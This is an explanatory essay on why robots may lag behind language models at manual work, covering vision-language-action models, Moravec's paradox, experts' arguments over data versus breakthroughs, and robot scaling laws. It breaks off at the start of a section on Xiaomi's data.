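# Why robots may lag behind language models: object recognition, soft materials, limb design, and the dispute over breakthroughs or scale

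## How robots are controlled, and why they might lag

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them through motors, under the control of a program. Factories have used robots for decades, mostly as arms that repeat one scripted movement inside a fence. Engineers now want a more general machine that can do whatever manual work a person asks of it, and they have borrowed much of their method from large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Language models already write software, analyse documents and do much other expert computer work, but so far robots do only a handful of manual jobs, nearly all in places arranged to suit them. No robot equivalent of ChatGPT is available to ordinary people, as Newman pointed out in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (2026).

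*What work can robots do?* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, found that robots can perform three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs. But according to El Español's *El muro de los costes* (2026), which goes through the study's charts, robots can do half of all physical tasks only at sites built around them, such as assembly lines, and cannot do another quarter at all. Robots compete with people on cost for 0.3% of job tasks, and a robot costs roughly four to six times as much as a human welder, cleaner or dishwasher.

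Commercial robots mostly fetch, carry and sort. In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) graded robots on concrete tasks for the research group Epoch AI. They found commercial machines picking warehouse goods, unloading boxes, delivering food and inspecting underwater cables, and one company, DYNA Robotics, whose robots had folded more than 200,000 towels for laundry customers in three months. Among humanoid robots, Agility Robotics' Digit has moved over 100,000 totes at a warehouse in Georgia, as ekriti.gr's *Αυτό το ανθρωποειδές ρομπότ έχει ήδη μετακινήσει 100.000 κιβώτια* reported. At a Chinese maker of wheel bearings, humanoids load parts with a success rate above 98%, though City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* puts their cycle at 35 to 40 seconds, compared with about 15 for a skilled worker. Vedomosti's *Андроиды выходят на смену* (2026) concludes that most factory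 humanoids are still test projects. More than 60% of the robots shipped in the first half of 2026 went into entertainment, data collection or research, according to a market estimate in Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*.

### From sensors to motors

A robot repeats a control loop many times a second. Cameras record the scene, and sensors in the joints measure the angle of each one. A program called the policy uses those readings to choose the next movement, and the motors carry it out. Each independent way a joint or limb can move is one degree of freedom. A human hand has about two dozen. A parallel-jaw gripper, the most common robot hand, has one, because its two flat fingers only open and close together. Roboticists use the word manipulation for grasping, moving or reshaping objects, as opposed to the robot moving itself around.

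Engineers used to write the policy by hand. For contact work they developed force control, which regulates how hard the robot pushes as well as where it moves. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026), Scott Kuindersma, formerly of Boston Dynamics, explained the idea with an arm that writes on a whiteboard. The program makes the arm behave as if a spring and a shock absorber held it in place. In the simplest form the force is F = k(x₀ − x) − bv, where x₀ is the target position, x the actual position, v the velocity, k the stiffness of the spring and b the strength of the damping. A small k in the direction of the board keeps the arm from crushing the marker, and a large k along the board keeps the letters neat. How easily a limb gives way under force is called its compliance. The method is more than forty years old and works well, but engineers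 have to know the robot, the surroundings and the task in advance to choose values such as k and b.

Today the policy is usually a neural network, and engineers train it in one of two ways. In reinforcement learning, the network controls a simulated robot and receives a numerical reward, for instance for moving forward without falling. A training program then adjusts the network so that movements with high rewards become more likely. Millions of simulated falls use only computer time. Humanoids learned to walk, dance and run this way, with help from a new type of electric motor that gives on impact. With conventional motors, the robot broke, Sangbae Kim of MIT told Quanta. At the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games, a robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds. The year before, the fastest took more than 20 seconds, according to the newsletter Understanding AI (2026).

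Simulation works when the simulated world behaves like the real one, which it nearly does for running. "The floor doesn't do anything," the head of one robot company told Understanding AI. But a bag of crisps or a pillow changes shape when a hand closes on it, in ways that are difficult to compute.

For manipulation, engineers rely on imitation learning, in which a network learns to reproduce recorded demonstrations. Most demonstrations come from teleoperation, where a person steers the robot from a distance while a computer records the camera images, joint positions and movements. The startup Physical Intelligence first trained its network on varied data from many tasks, a long stage called pretraining. It then taught a robot to turn a sock inside out through fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on one task, using 176 successful examples that took about eight hours to record. Across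 a set of such household tasks, its robots succeeded 52% of the time, and on nearly all of the tasks they took four to ten times as long as a person.

### How a vision-language-action model works

The leading type of policy for manipulation is the vision-language-action model, or VLA, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Engineers start with a model trained on images and text, which already connects the word "fridge" with the look of a fridge, and train it further to output movements. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent VLA from Physical Intelligence in enough detail to follow a single step.

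The robot starts with an observation o, made up of several camera images and the current position of every joint, and a context C, which at its simplest is an instruction such as "clean up the kitchen". A planning network with the same architecture as the main network breaks the instruction into smaller ones, such as "open the fridge door". A separate image generator can add pictures of what the cameras should show once the door is open, because the instruction doesn't specify how the arm should grip the handle. All of this goes into the main network, called the backbone, which has about four billion adjustable numbers and was originally a vision-language model from Google. A smaller network with 860 million, called the action expert, takes the backbone's internal activity as input and produces an action chunk, a short series of commands for the joints or the gripper. The robot often carries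 out only the first part of the chunk before taking new pictures and starting again, so it soon corrects small prediction errors.

The action expert uses a technique called flow matching, which starts with random numbers and adjusts them in small steps until they form a movement like those in the training data. This helps when demonstrations differ. If half the demonstrators moved the arm to the left of a cup and half to the right, a network trained to output the average would drive the arm into the cup, while flow matching can produce a movement that passes on one side.

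Training adjusts the network to maximize the average of log π(a | o, C), where π(a | o, C) is the probability that the policy gives to the recorded movement a, given the sensor readings o and the context C. The policy therefore copies the recorded movements, good or bad. Ai and colleagues use this to learn even from failures. Annotators score the quality of each recording from 1 to 5, and the score becomes part of the context. When the robot is in use, the operator sets the score to 5.

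Learning by copying is also limited because the observations contain images and joint positions but no measurements of force. Carolina Parada of Google DeepMind acknowledged to Quanta that vision-language-action models (VLAs) basically learn to move between poses, but said the approach had gone further than her team expected.

General-purpose language models have recently begun to control robots too, without being trained to. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies from 2026 in which OpenAI's Astra beat leading vision-language-action models (VLAs) at manipulation. But in tests by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, language models handled objects far better when they worked through a VLA than when they directed the arm themselves, which suggests a division of labour. It is not yet clear which arrangement works better. In both, the robot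 is controlled at least partly by a language model, so comparing robots with language models is partly comparing the same programs in two different jobs.

### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, while the perception and movement of a one-year-old remained nearly impossible to reproduce. This is known as Moravec's paradox. A November 2026 benchmark showed a similar gap between tasks performed by one simulated humanoid. The firm Artificial Analysis had nine language models write code to direct the humanoid while a separate controller kept it balanced. All nine got full marks for walking through a warehouse without disturbing the packages. None put any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 dishwasher trials they racked five dishes in total, as Laurente-Ticong reported in *OpenAI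 Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*.

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Natural selection has worked on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and on abstract reasoning for perhaps a hundred thousand. The older skills are highly refined, and people underrate them because they use them without awareness. If he is right, an engineer who wants to reproduce a hand's skill has to recreate an enormous amount of unconscious processing.

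The other explanation is a shortage of data. The web and a large part of all the books ever written were already available to train language models, but nobody had been recording how people move their fingers. Companies are now paying to collect this data. The startup Asimov puts sensors on people at work, and AgiBot of Shanghai runs a 3,000-square-metre hall where operators steer robots through chores. Maniformer, a Chinese supplier, has gathered more than a million hours of data in under a year, at about $12 per usable hour, according to ChinaTalk's *Robots Still Suck*.

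Both explanations predict a lag, but they differ on how long it will last. The order in which robots have gained abilities offers some evidence. Vision and walking evolved long before skilled hands, so if evolutionary age set the difficulty, robots should have acquired them last. Instead they came first, as the data explanation would predict, because photographs were plentiful online and simulated falls were easy to produce. This progress is still incomplete. Kuindersma and Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics both told Quanta that their humanoids could not yet be trusted with every staircase and door. The evolutionary explanation could still account for why a person does not need 176 tries to turn a sock inside out. Inherited machinery may be what lets people learn from so little data, in which case robots would need more data to make up for lacking it, and nobody yet knows how much.

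### The kitchen argument

The case for a long lag is easiest to examine with one job in view. Take a cook in a small restaurant.

1. A cook must recognise ingredients in any state: half an onion, lettuce that has begun to wilt, a sauce about to burn.
2. A cook must handle deformable objects, which change shape in the hand. Dough stretches, fish flakes, lettuce tears.
3. A cook must reach into cramped places, such as the back of a packed fridge.
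4. A cook must do all of this at arm's length from colleagues without hurting them.
5. Present methods do none of these things well enough for the job.
6. More of the same (more data, larger models, more practice with present sensors and bodies) will not get there.

It follows that a robot cook has to wait for a breakthrough, while language models, which need no hands, carry on ahead.

The description of the kitchen job is fair, but an owner can change the job to suit robots. Zippy's robot arms already cook meat in professional kitchens at about 60% of human speed, after people have peeled and cut the ingredients. A kitchen designed around such arms would have fewer tight corners and fewer people within reach. This would help a chain opening new sites more than it would help a small restaurant.

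The evidence also supports the claim that present methods fall short. Rivière and Denain put cooking in the lowest of their five grades, "early research stage". In February 2026 they knew of no general robot that had made pasta or a salad, and none that could learn a new recipe from a few demonstrations. Robots have improved since, but the Hindustan Times article from December still lists greasy kitchens among the places where steady daily work is hardest. A robot also needs all four abilities at once, so a serious weakness in any one is enough to keep it out of the kitchen.

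Experts disagree about whether scaling up current methods will produce capable robots. Brooks asserts in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that it won't, however much investors spend on training. Frank Park, who wrote a standard robotics textbook, told Quanta that the VLA approach is "doomed to fail". Russ Tedrake of MIT has argued for large-scale data collection and large pretrained models. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist interviewed by The Robot Report, did not rule out capable humanoids but thought they would take more than ten years, with dexterity as the main obstacle.

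Robots' poor performance today and forecasters' past errors don't settle whether robots will lag behind language models. A 52% success rate is far too low for a restaurant, but a single measurement doesn't show how fast robots are improving. Bhamidipaty and colleagues cite a Wall Street analyst who said in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and a South Korean minister who promised in 2005 that every household would have a robot by 2020. These forecasts are good reasons to distrust predicted dates, but they are weak evidence about methods developed since.

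### Scale, engineering or breakthrough

Part of the disagreement comes from the phrase "not solved", which covers three different situations.

Some tasks may need only scale, meaning that present sensors, bodies and training methods would master them given affordable amounts of data, computation and practice. Household chores are a plausible example. Humanoids from the robot maker Figure tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes they had never been in. They completed the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a model trained without the company's dataset of human behaviour, as Salvador reported in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026). The added data accounted for most of the robots' success, though they still failed too often to be reliable household help.

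Robots may instead need more engineering, where the principle already works but someone has to make it fast, cheap, sturdy and safe. A group called Robocurve rewrote the software through which Astra moved a pair of real arms, but kept the same language model. Success at standing three bottles upright rose from 5 in 10 to 10 in 10, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. Reflex, a robot company in Brooklyn, wants the wires in its machines to survive at least 20 million bends. Such work can take years without anyone discovering anything. One roboticist told ChinaTalk that a finished robot "brain" would be only about 20% of the way to any real effect on the world.

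Robots may instead need a breakthrough, such as a new kind of sensor, body, material or learning method, because more of the present ones would not be enough. Park thinks the current learning method must be replaced. Hardly anyone says the same of the motors. Most of the experts Quanta interviewed expected a new mix of hardware and software, and none thought artificial muscles or other new materials were necessary. Some problems are hard to classify. Newman notes that companies have packed thousands of touch sensors into a robot fingertip, but none that withstand heavy use. We will know whether this is a durability problem or requires a new invention only once someone has fixed it.

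The most direct way to tell these situations apart is to measure how failures decline as training data grows. Engineers could record the share of failed attempts, E, at increasing amounts of data, D, and fit a scaling law, E = E₀ + A·D^(−α). Here α determines how quickly the robot improves, and E₀ is the error that no amount of data removes. Figure's robots failed in 44% of trials. Suppose, for illustration, that a kitchen could tolerate 1% and that E₀ is zero. If each tenfold increase in data halved the failures, Figure would need six such increases, or a million times the data, which nobody could afford. If each tenfold increase cut failures to a quarter, three would be enough. If E₀ were 5%, no amount of data would bring failures down to 1%.

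A robot can have a minimum error rate that more training won't lower if its sensors don't supply the information it needs. If hard and ripe avocados look the same and a share p of them is ripe, a policy that has only camera images will misjudge at least the smaller of p and 1 − p, however many avocados it was trained on. Such claims need checking, because the robot may get the information another way. Squeezing an avocado changes the finger positions, and in many newer motors the electric current tracks force closely enough to serve as a sensor. The roboticist Benjie Holson included turning a key and spreading peanut butter in a list of challenges partly because he thought they required force readings. Physical Intelligence's robots did both with cameras alone, he told Scientific American in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*.

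Another check, to which Tedrake gives a lot of weight, is teleoperation, in which a skilled person does the task through the robot's own cameras and motors. If the person succeeds, the robot's body and sensors are good enough and the fault is in its policy, which more data or a better learning method might fix. If the person also fails, the cause may be the hand, a missing sense, or just a clumsy remote control.

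The error curve will also flatten when all the recordings come from the same few kitchens, so a flat curve alone does not prove that a breakthrough is needed. It therefore matters whether success carries over to new objects and places. Roboticists call this transfer, and Rivière and Denain consider it the main bottleneck. Engineers can test whether a missing sensor is to blame by training the same policy on the same tasks with and without that sensor, then comparing the levels at which the errors settle.

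## The case that current methods will not be enough

Rodney Brooks, Frank Park and Ken Goldberg all think companies are promising general-purpose robots far too soon, but they give different reasons. Brooks, who has worked with robots since the 1970s, thinks companies are recording the wrong data. Park, of Seoul National University, thinks they are training the wrong kind of model. Goldberg, of the University of California, Berkeley, mostly objects to the timetable. He accepts that learning from data will eventually produce a general-purpose robot, but thinks nobody is close to having enough data. Brooks and Goldberg have a commercial interest in the question. Brooks's company sells wheeled warehouse robots, and Goldberg co-founded Ambi Robotics, whose machines sort parcels.

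### Brooks: video leaves out touch

End-to-end learning means training a network to go from raw input to finished output, with no hand-designed steps in between. Many robotics companies reason that because it has succeeded at speech recognition, image labelling and language, it should succeed at dexterity next. Brooks's first premise is that none of those three successes started from raw input.

Before a speech network learns anything, engineers sample the microphone signal about 16,000 times a second, cut it into overlapping frames of about 25 milliseconds and split each frame into frequency bands. For images, they use convolution, which applies the same small pattern detectors at every position, so the network recognises a cat in the lower left of a picture just as it would in the middle. Kunihiko Fukushima based that design on studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys. For language,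 a program called a tokenizer splits text into fragments, using a vocabulary of about 50,000 for English. GPT-3 turned each fragment into a list of 12,288 numbers.

His second premise is that these front ends grew out of older technologies for sending sounds, pictures and words to people elsewhere. Telephone engineers, for example, had worked out which parts of a voice signal a listener needs, and they knew they were right because the person at the other end could understand the call. Touch has no such history, and nobody has a standard way to record what a hand feels, store it and play it back to another hand.

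The third premise is that human dexterity depends on touch. Brooks cites laboratory work, including a film of a woman who took four times as long to light a match once her fingertips were numb. He concludes that video of people's hands, which Tesla and Figure were both collecting in 2025, lacks what a robot has to learn, so more video of the same kind would not supply it.

The history is the weakest part of this argument. Brooks himself notes that software learns the word fragments and their lists of numbers from text, so engineers supplied only the format. Vision transformers, a newer type of image model, drop most of the convolutional structure but do as well as networks that keep it when trained on enough pictures. A good front end may therefore reduce the amount of data needed without being essential. But robot companies have little data, so they may still need one.

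The telephone test also works against Brooks. If a signal is good enough whenever a person can work from it, then a robot's cameras are good enough for any task a person can do by teleoperating the robot with almost no sense of touch. This slightly overstates what the cameras provide, because the operator has spent a lifetime touching things and can guess from how a tomato looks how hard to squeeze it. A network trained only on video has to get that knowledge some other way.

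Cameras can capture some of the information that touch provides. Brooks pointed to Benjie Holson's list of fifteen chores as a fair sample of what a humanoid would have to master. Less than four months later, Physical Intelligence's robots had done ten of them, including the hardest chore in three of the five categories, mostly with under nine hours of new data per chore. The company said the other two hardest chores were physically impossible for its robot. The robot has no force sensors, but Holson told Scientific American that its cameras show the rubber on the fingers bending and the knife pressing into the bread, and the network infers the force from that. The robots still failed about half the time, so Brooks could still be right about reliable work.

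His argument is stronger for tasks where no camera can see the contact, as in his example of reaching into the inside pocket of a bag, telling the objects apart by feel and pulling out the right one.

One reader of the essay objected more generally that robots might learn to use their hands from enough video, just as language models learned language from text. Sceptics used to say that no machine could master language from text alone, because words refer to things and a computer has no contact with them. Brooks admits in the essay that the models' success surprised him.

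The precedent of language models is a good reason to distrust experts' intuitions about what a learner must have. But a language model is trained on text, which is exactly what it has to produce. A robot has to produce forces, and a video shows those only when something visibly bends.

Brooks's claim is narrower than his title suggests. He told another reader he was arguing only that ordinary colour cameras, as used by Tesla and Figure, would not be enough. He praises a device from Pulkit Agrawal's laboratory at MIT, in which a person wears a glove with a robot hand fixed about 10 centimetres from their own. The robot hand copies the wearer's finger movements and records what it touches, while the wearer feels some of the resistance at the joints. If devices like this work and are cheap enough, building the missing front end is an engineering problem. If useful touch data needs something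 closer to skin, which Brooks thinks it partly does, building it may take a breakthrough.

Some people who build robots partly agree. Carolina Parada of Google DeepMind told Quanta Magazine that even an internet-sized collection of recorded positions would very likely not be enough on its own. Scott Kuindersma, formerly of Boston Dynamics, thought it was an overstatement to say that every useful task needs force control, but he could not imagine a useful autonomous humanoid without it.

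In September 2025 Brooks forecast that the first profitable deployment of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. In a 2024 passage quoted by Understanding AI, he said he had rarely seen a technology reach deployed robots less than ten years after its first laboratory demonstration. He based his forecast on this rule of thumb and his view that no laboratory had yet demonstrated real dexterity.

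Brooks has since predicted that deployable dexterity will stay "pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". In a mid-2026 update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he also kept his older estimate that dexterous robot hands will become generally available no earlier than 2030 and, he hopes, by 2040.

The rule of thumb is based on long experience, but applying it takes a lot of judgement. Someone who counts Physical Intelligence's chores as a demonstration of dexterity would start the ten years at the end of 2025. "Minimal dexterity" is also vague enough that people could argue about whether a humanoid loading parts in a factory already has it.

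### Park and Brooks: the wrong kind of model

Park thinks the problem is more fundamental than the recordings. He told Quanta that the VLA architecture is "just all wrong", and he wants to replace it with models that can learn basic physical concepts, such as force and acceleration, at their foundation.

The spring formula from force control illustrates his concern. A VLA mostly outputs positions, and when a stiff arm touches something, an error in position becomes a force. Suppose the arm behaves like a spring with a stiffness of 5,000 newtons per metre, and the policy's target position is 2 millimetres too deep. The arm then pushes with 5,000 × 0.002 = 10 newtons, about the weight of a kilogram bag of sugar. That is enough to ruin a raspberry, though not to harm a cardboard box. Heavy limbs make the problem worse because they are harder to stop.

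Robots can partly avoid the problem by moving slowly. Agrawal compared this to pushing a chair with a car. At a crawl, the driver can place the chair precisely by watching the car's position and ignore the force. This partly explains why Boston Dynamics' humanoid Atlas moves slowly when it grasps car parts but gracefully when it touches only the floor. It may also help explain why Physical Intelligence's robots were so slow at their chores.

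A policy that outputs only positions can still apply a chosen force by aiming slightly inside the object, so that the spring pushes against it. A network can learn how far inside to aim.

Engineers could also keep the VLA but feed it force readings and have it output a stiffness along with each position. If that worked, Park would be right about what is missing but wrong that the approach is doomed. The startup Devol Robots has gone further from the standard design with a model that, according to an article it contributed to GeekWire, takes in force and torque readings from every joint and follows how they change over time. A fair test of Park's view would be to train a physics-based model and a VLA that takes in force readings on the same recordings. To support Park's view, the physics-based model would have to win by a margin that extra data did not close.

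Park gave a second reason in a 2025 debate, summarised in *Will Data Solve Robotics?* (Grassmann, 2025). He argued that a model that handles more than 99% of situations can still do terrible damage in the rest, as self-driving cars have shown. He would therefore build known regularities into the model. One is equivariance, which guarantees that if the whole scene turns by 30 degrees, the planned movement does too. Park says that a model with all the necessary regularities built in is no longer a foundation model, meaning a large general model trained on very broad data.

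That last point is partly about terminology. Convolutional networks have the same kind of regularity built in, for shifts instead of rotations, and people still count them as a triumph of learning. The worry about rare failures is more serious, but built-in geometry would prevent only some of them, and it would not stop a robot from mistaking a glass bowl for a plastic one.

Brooks also objects to the structure of most robot policies, which he says map current sensor readings to immediate actions. He suspects that people instead follow a plan and adjust how they carry it out according to what they feel. Someone striking a match, for example, presses until the head catches and then eases off. He bases this guess on his own experience and some research on touch. If he is right, a robot needs to learn both the plan and how touch should modify it.

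Current systems already do some planning. Physical Intelligence's π0.7, for example, uses smaller instructions and goal pictures. According to Understanding AI, the company has also given a model up to 15 minutes of memory by compressing past observations into text. But these plans consist of words and pictures, and Brooks has in mind something finer, where a slight slip under a fingertip changes the next movement.

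It is also unclear who will build the longer plans. Théophile Gervet of the startup Genesis AI told Understanding AI that robot companies should concentrate on skills lasting five to ten minutes and leave the rest to general-purpose AI companies. The newsletter questioned whether the work can be divided this way, since people often change the whole plan because of something they notice halfway through a step.

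### Goldberg: the 100,000-year data gap

Brooks and Park would still object if robot data were plentiful. Goldberg's argument is about quantity. He set it out in a *Science Robotics* editorial, Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, developing a comparison by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence. He asks how long a person would need to read everything that went into a large vision-language model:

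years = words ÷ (words read per hour × hours per year)

In A3's podcast interview *Ken Goldberg* (2025), Goldberg put the total reading time at 1.2 billion hours. At a brisk 300 words a minute, or 18,000 an hour, that is about 22 trillion words. He counts 10,000 hours as a year, slightly more than a real year contains, which assumes reading without breaks or sleep. That gives 120,000 years, which he rounds down to 100,000.

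The largest robot dataset he knew of in mid-2025 held about one year of recordings, which many robots and operators had taken just under a year to collect. At that rate, he wrote, it would take 100,000 years to collect as much data for a robot as ChatGPT had.

The estimate depends heavily on the inputs. *The Scale of Robot Training* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2026) also uses a reading speed of 300 words a minute, with 1.3 tokens (the fragments a language model reads) per word. Its result is 100 million hours, or 20,000 years, because it assumes less text and a reader who stops to sleep.

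Goldberg's 100,000-year estimate also holds only if nobody speeds up data collection, and companies such as Maniformer already have. At Maniformer's price of about $12 per usable hour, 1.2 billion hours would cost around $14 billion, less than the largest technology companies each spend on data centres in a year. But most of the new data is first-person video from wearable cameras, which is not what Goldberg had in mind. Jang (2026), in *Smooth Exponentials for Robotics*, puts typical collections at millions of hours of such video but only tens of thousands of hours of data from teleoperated robots.

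The comparison also leaves out the training a robot's model already has. A VLA is built on a vision-language model and keeps much of what that model learned from the 100,000 years of reading, so it mainly has to learn to move.

An hour of robot work may not be comparable to an hour of reading. Nearly every sentence in a book contains something new, while a robot folding its five-hundredth towel records thousands of nearly identical pictures. By this reasoning, an hour of robot work teaches less, so the true gap is larger. Goldberg also thinks it is larger, because movement is more complicated than text. However, a ten-year-old has been awake for only about 50,000 hours and can already make a sandwich. Reading time measures how much data language models consumed, which is little evidence of how much robots need.

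In *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, the roboticist Chris Paxton measured robot data in tokens. He set a target of 2 trillion, roughly what Meta used to train its Llama 2 model. A camera image amounts to hundreds of tokens, but he counted each as one because successive images are so alike. At ten images a second, a robot working around the clock would need about 6,300 years to reach the target. He multiplied that by roughly ten to allow for stoppages and useless footage, and got 70,000 years.

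Paxton then pointed out that a fleet of 1,000 robots would divide the wait by 1,000. If simulation and human video each cut the need for real robot data by another factor of ten, the wait falls to 0.7 years, at a cost of roughly a billion dollars. He acknowledges that the savings may not multiply like this. If the hard part is the contact between gripper and object, simulation and video could both fail to capture it.

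Goldberg sees limits in both simulation and online video as sources of training data for manipulation. A simulation error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but computers cannot yet recover precise three-dimensional finger movements from two-dimensional footage. Jang replies that robots do not need such precision from most of their data. He used to think home robots would require millions of hours of teleoperation in customers' homes. He now thinks a robot can learn broadly from video of people and then needs only a little data of its own to learn control.

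Goldberg told A3 that his calculation was "somewhat naive" and that he did not expect anyone to wait 100,000 years. The calculation shows that robot data was extremely scarce in 2025, but not when a capable robot will arrive.

### Useful robots first

Goldberg proposes putting robots to work before they are general-purpose and letting them collect data on the job. To make them reliable enough to sell, he would combine learning with what he calls good old-fashioned engineering. This includes inverse kinematics, which calculates the joint angles that put a hand in a given place, and motion planning, which finds a path that avoids obstacles. Engineers can test and repair each part separately, which they cannot do with a single end-to-end network.

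Goldberg's main example is Ambi. Its first robots picked up parcels successfully more than 90% of the time, which was enough for customers to buy them. They still drop a parcel a few times an hour, and a person has to step in. Over four years they handled more than 100 million parcels and recorded 22 years of data, which the company had kept partly for maintenance. Ambi then trained a new model on just 1% of that data, and it picked more accurately than the old one. Better robots attract more customers, who produce more data, a loop Goldberg calls a flywheel.

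Physical Intelligence has since published similar evidence from Weave, a laundry company whose robots fold clothes. When engineers included Weave's own recordings in pretraining, the robots had 42% fewer repeated missed grasps per load, and people had to intervene half as often.

In both cases, data from a job mostly improved performance at that same job, which is far from producing a general-purpose robot. Goldberg himself says such a robot needs varied data, and a parcel-sorting robot records the same conveyor belt all day. Paxton says the data from nearly all robots now at work has the same lack of variety.

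Goldberg proposes adding one neighbouring skill at a time. Ambi has moved from sorting parcels to stacking them on pallets, using its images of real parcels and practice in simulation. He says the new machine leaves 30% less empty space than a competing system. He imagines robots spreading from warehouses to factories, then to hospitals and finally to homes. No company has yet made that progression, and going from boxes to lettuce looks like a much larger step than going from sorting to stacking.

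In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), he estimated that it would take more than ten years. He had softened slightly by November 2025, when he told A3 that he would bet against two years and was not sure about ten.

### The *Science Robotics* debate

In May 2025 Goldberg chaired a debate at a large robotics conference in Atlanta on whether data will solve robotics and automation. A version appeared in *Science Robotics* that August as *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025). Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake of MIT and Animesh Garg of Georgia Tech argued that it will. Leslie Kaelbling of MIT, Aude Billard of the Swiss university EPFL and Park argued that it won't.

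The speakers were defending assigned positions, so the line-up should not be read as a poll of their views. According to Grassmann, who wrote up the recording, each argued the assigned side for three minutes and then drifted towards their own opinion, which in all six cases was somewhere in the middle. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* describes Garg as favouring a hybrid of data and models. But Park evidently meant much of what he said, since he was still attacking VLAs ten months later.

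Tedrake gave the most concrete evidence for relying on data. His team had trained a two-armed robot with simple grippers to core and slice apples of different sizes and firmness. As the team added demonstrations from more tasks, the robot began to recover from mistakes, an ability engineers had previously had to program by hand. Rus argued that equations describe tidy settings well but cannot capture jobs like folding laundry. Garg thought good theory would have to follow a long period of experiment, and that data was giving a fragmented field a common foundation.

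Billard accepted that robots need data but called scaling wasteful, because only recordings that contain something new are worth having. Kaelbling warned that systems without models of the world work until they suddenly fail. She described intelligence as a mixture of prior knowledge and data, and asked how much of each a robot should have.

The two sides overlap on that question. Rus argued for data but said that transformers, the type of network behind language models and most VLAs, were unsuitable for robots. On that point she is closer to Park than to many of the companies betting on data. When an audience member asked about synthetic data, Grassmann noted with some glee that such data comes from a model. A company that trains a robot in simulation already relies on physics that somebody wrote down.

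Paxton came away more convinced by data. He used to favour planning and separate modules, but in *Maybe Data Really is All You Need* he says he changed his mind, largely because recording data had become so cheap. A mobile kit with four arms, two that the operator moves and two that copy them, now costs just over $30,000, about as much as a single research arm did when he was a student. He expects data to solve robotics "eventually". Tedrake, who had argued the same side on stage, said it might take decades.

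## The case that more data and larger models will be enough

Physical Intelligence, the startup Generalist AI and Russ Tedrake of MIT are all relying on more data to improve robots. Their reasoning is roughly that a skilled person can already do a lot of useful work through a robot's own cameras and grippers, so the weak part is usually the policy that controls the robot. In vision and language, programs that learned from huge datasets overtook programs that experts had written by hand. Nobody had recorded such a dataset for robots, but companies are now doing so. If robots keep improving as the dataset grows, no breakthrough will be needed.

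Recent history gives this view some support. Physical Intelligence published its first general policy, π0, in October 2024. By April 2025, a robot running a successor could clean up a kitchen it had never been in, and in March 2026 the company added memory for tasks longer than ten minutes.

### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued that AI researchers had spent seventy years building their own knowledge into programs. This helped at first but later held them back, and general methods that could use more computing power eventually did better. Chess programs beat the world champion by searching enormous numbers of positions, using little of what grandmasters know about chess. General methods also did better in speech recognition and computer vision, and large language models later learned grammar without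 rules written by linguists. On this view, such methods will also replace the grasp planners and contact models that roboticists write by hand.

Sutton's lesson is about computing power, though, and robots also need recordings of some physical tasks. A Go program can play itself millions of times, so more computing gives it more experience. A simulated humanoid can practise running in the same way, but someone has to record the buttering of bread in a real kitchen. The lesson is a good reason to prefer learning to hand-written rules, but it doesn't show that the recordings will be affordable. It also depends on the program getting the information it needs. A chess program receives the whole position, and no amount of search would make up for leaving the queen out of its input.

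### Scaling laws for robots

The simplest scaling law relates errors to the amount of data alone. Astribot's *Mind to Hand* (2025), a report from a robot maker, gives the fuller version that researchers usually fit to language models, with a term for the size of the network:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the average prediction error, N is the number of parameters (adjustable values) in the network, D is the amount of data, and E is the error floor. The other letters are fitted constants. If β is 0.3, each doubling of the data cuts the B term by 19%, whether from 100 hours to 200 or from one million to two million. Each further 19% cut therefore takes twice as much additional data as the one before.

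In November 2025, Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported that a robot model follows a law of this type. The company had 270,000 hours of recorded manipulation from thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces. Engineers pretrained copies of the network on different amounts of this data and fine-tuned them on the same 16 sets of tasks, which included building with Lego and packing fast food. They measured how far each copy's predicted movements were from recorded ones it had not seen. The error followed L(D) = (D_c/D)^α, where D is the number of recorded movement sequences used in pretraining and D_c and α are fitted constants. The company uses the curve to estimate, for example, how well a model would predict the handling of clothes after pretraining on a billion sequences.

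This formula has no E term, so it implies that enough data would bring the error down to zero. The engineers assumed this when they chose the formula, and a good fit over the range they tested doesn't prove it.

Network size also mattered, since networks with one billion parameters stopped improving early while those with six or seven billion continued to improve. Researchers had previously seen language models level off in the same way at around ten million parameters. Generalist AI suggests that a network must be much larger than a language model before more data improves its physical skill, which would fit Moravec's paradox.

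The company also ran blind comparisons on real robots. More pretraining raised the success rate even with only 5.6 hours of data from the tasks themselves. The highest success rates, up to 99%, came from models that had all the pretraining data and more than 550 hours of task data, or about 14 working weeks of demonstrations.

### An extrapolation from Xiaomi's robots

Xiaomi Robotics' *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (July 2026) reports success rates at several amounts of data, so readers can work out what a scaling law would mean for a job. The company gathered more than 100,000 hours of footage with hand-held grippers. A person carries the gripper around and picks things up with it while cameras record, so no robot is needed. Another AI model described all the footage in about two weeks.

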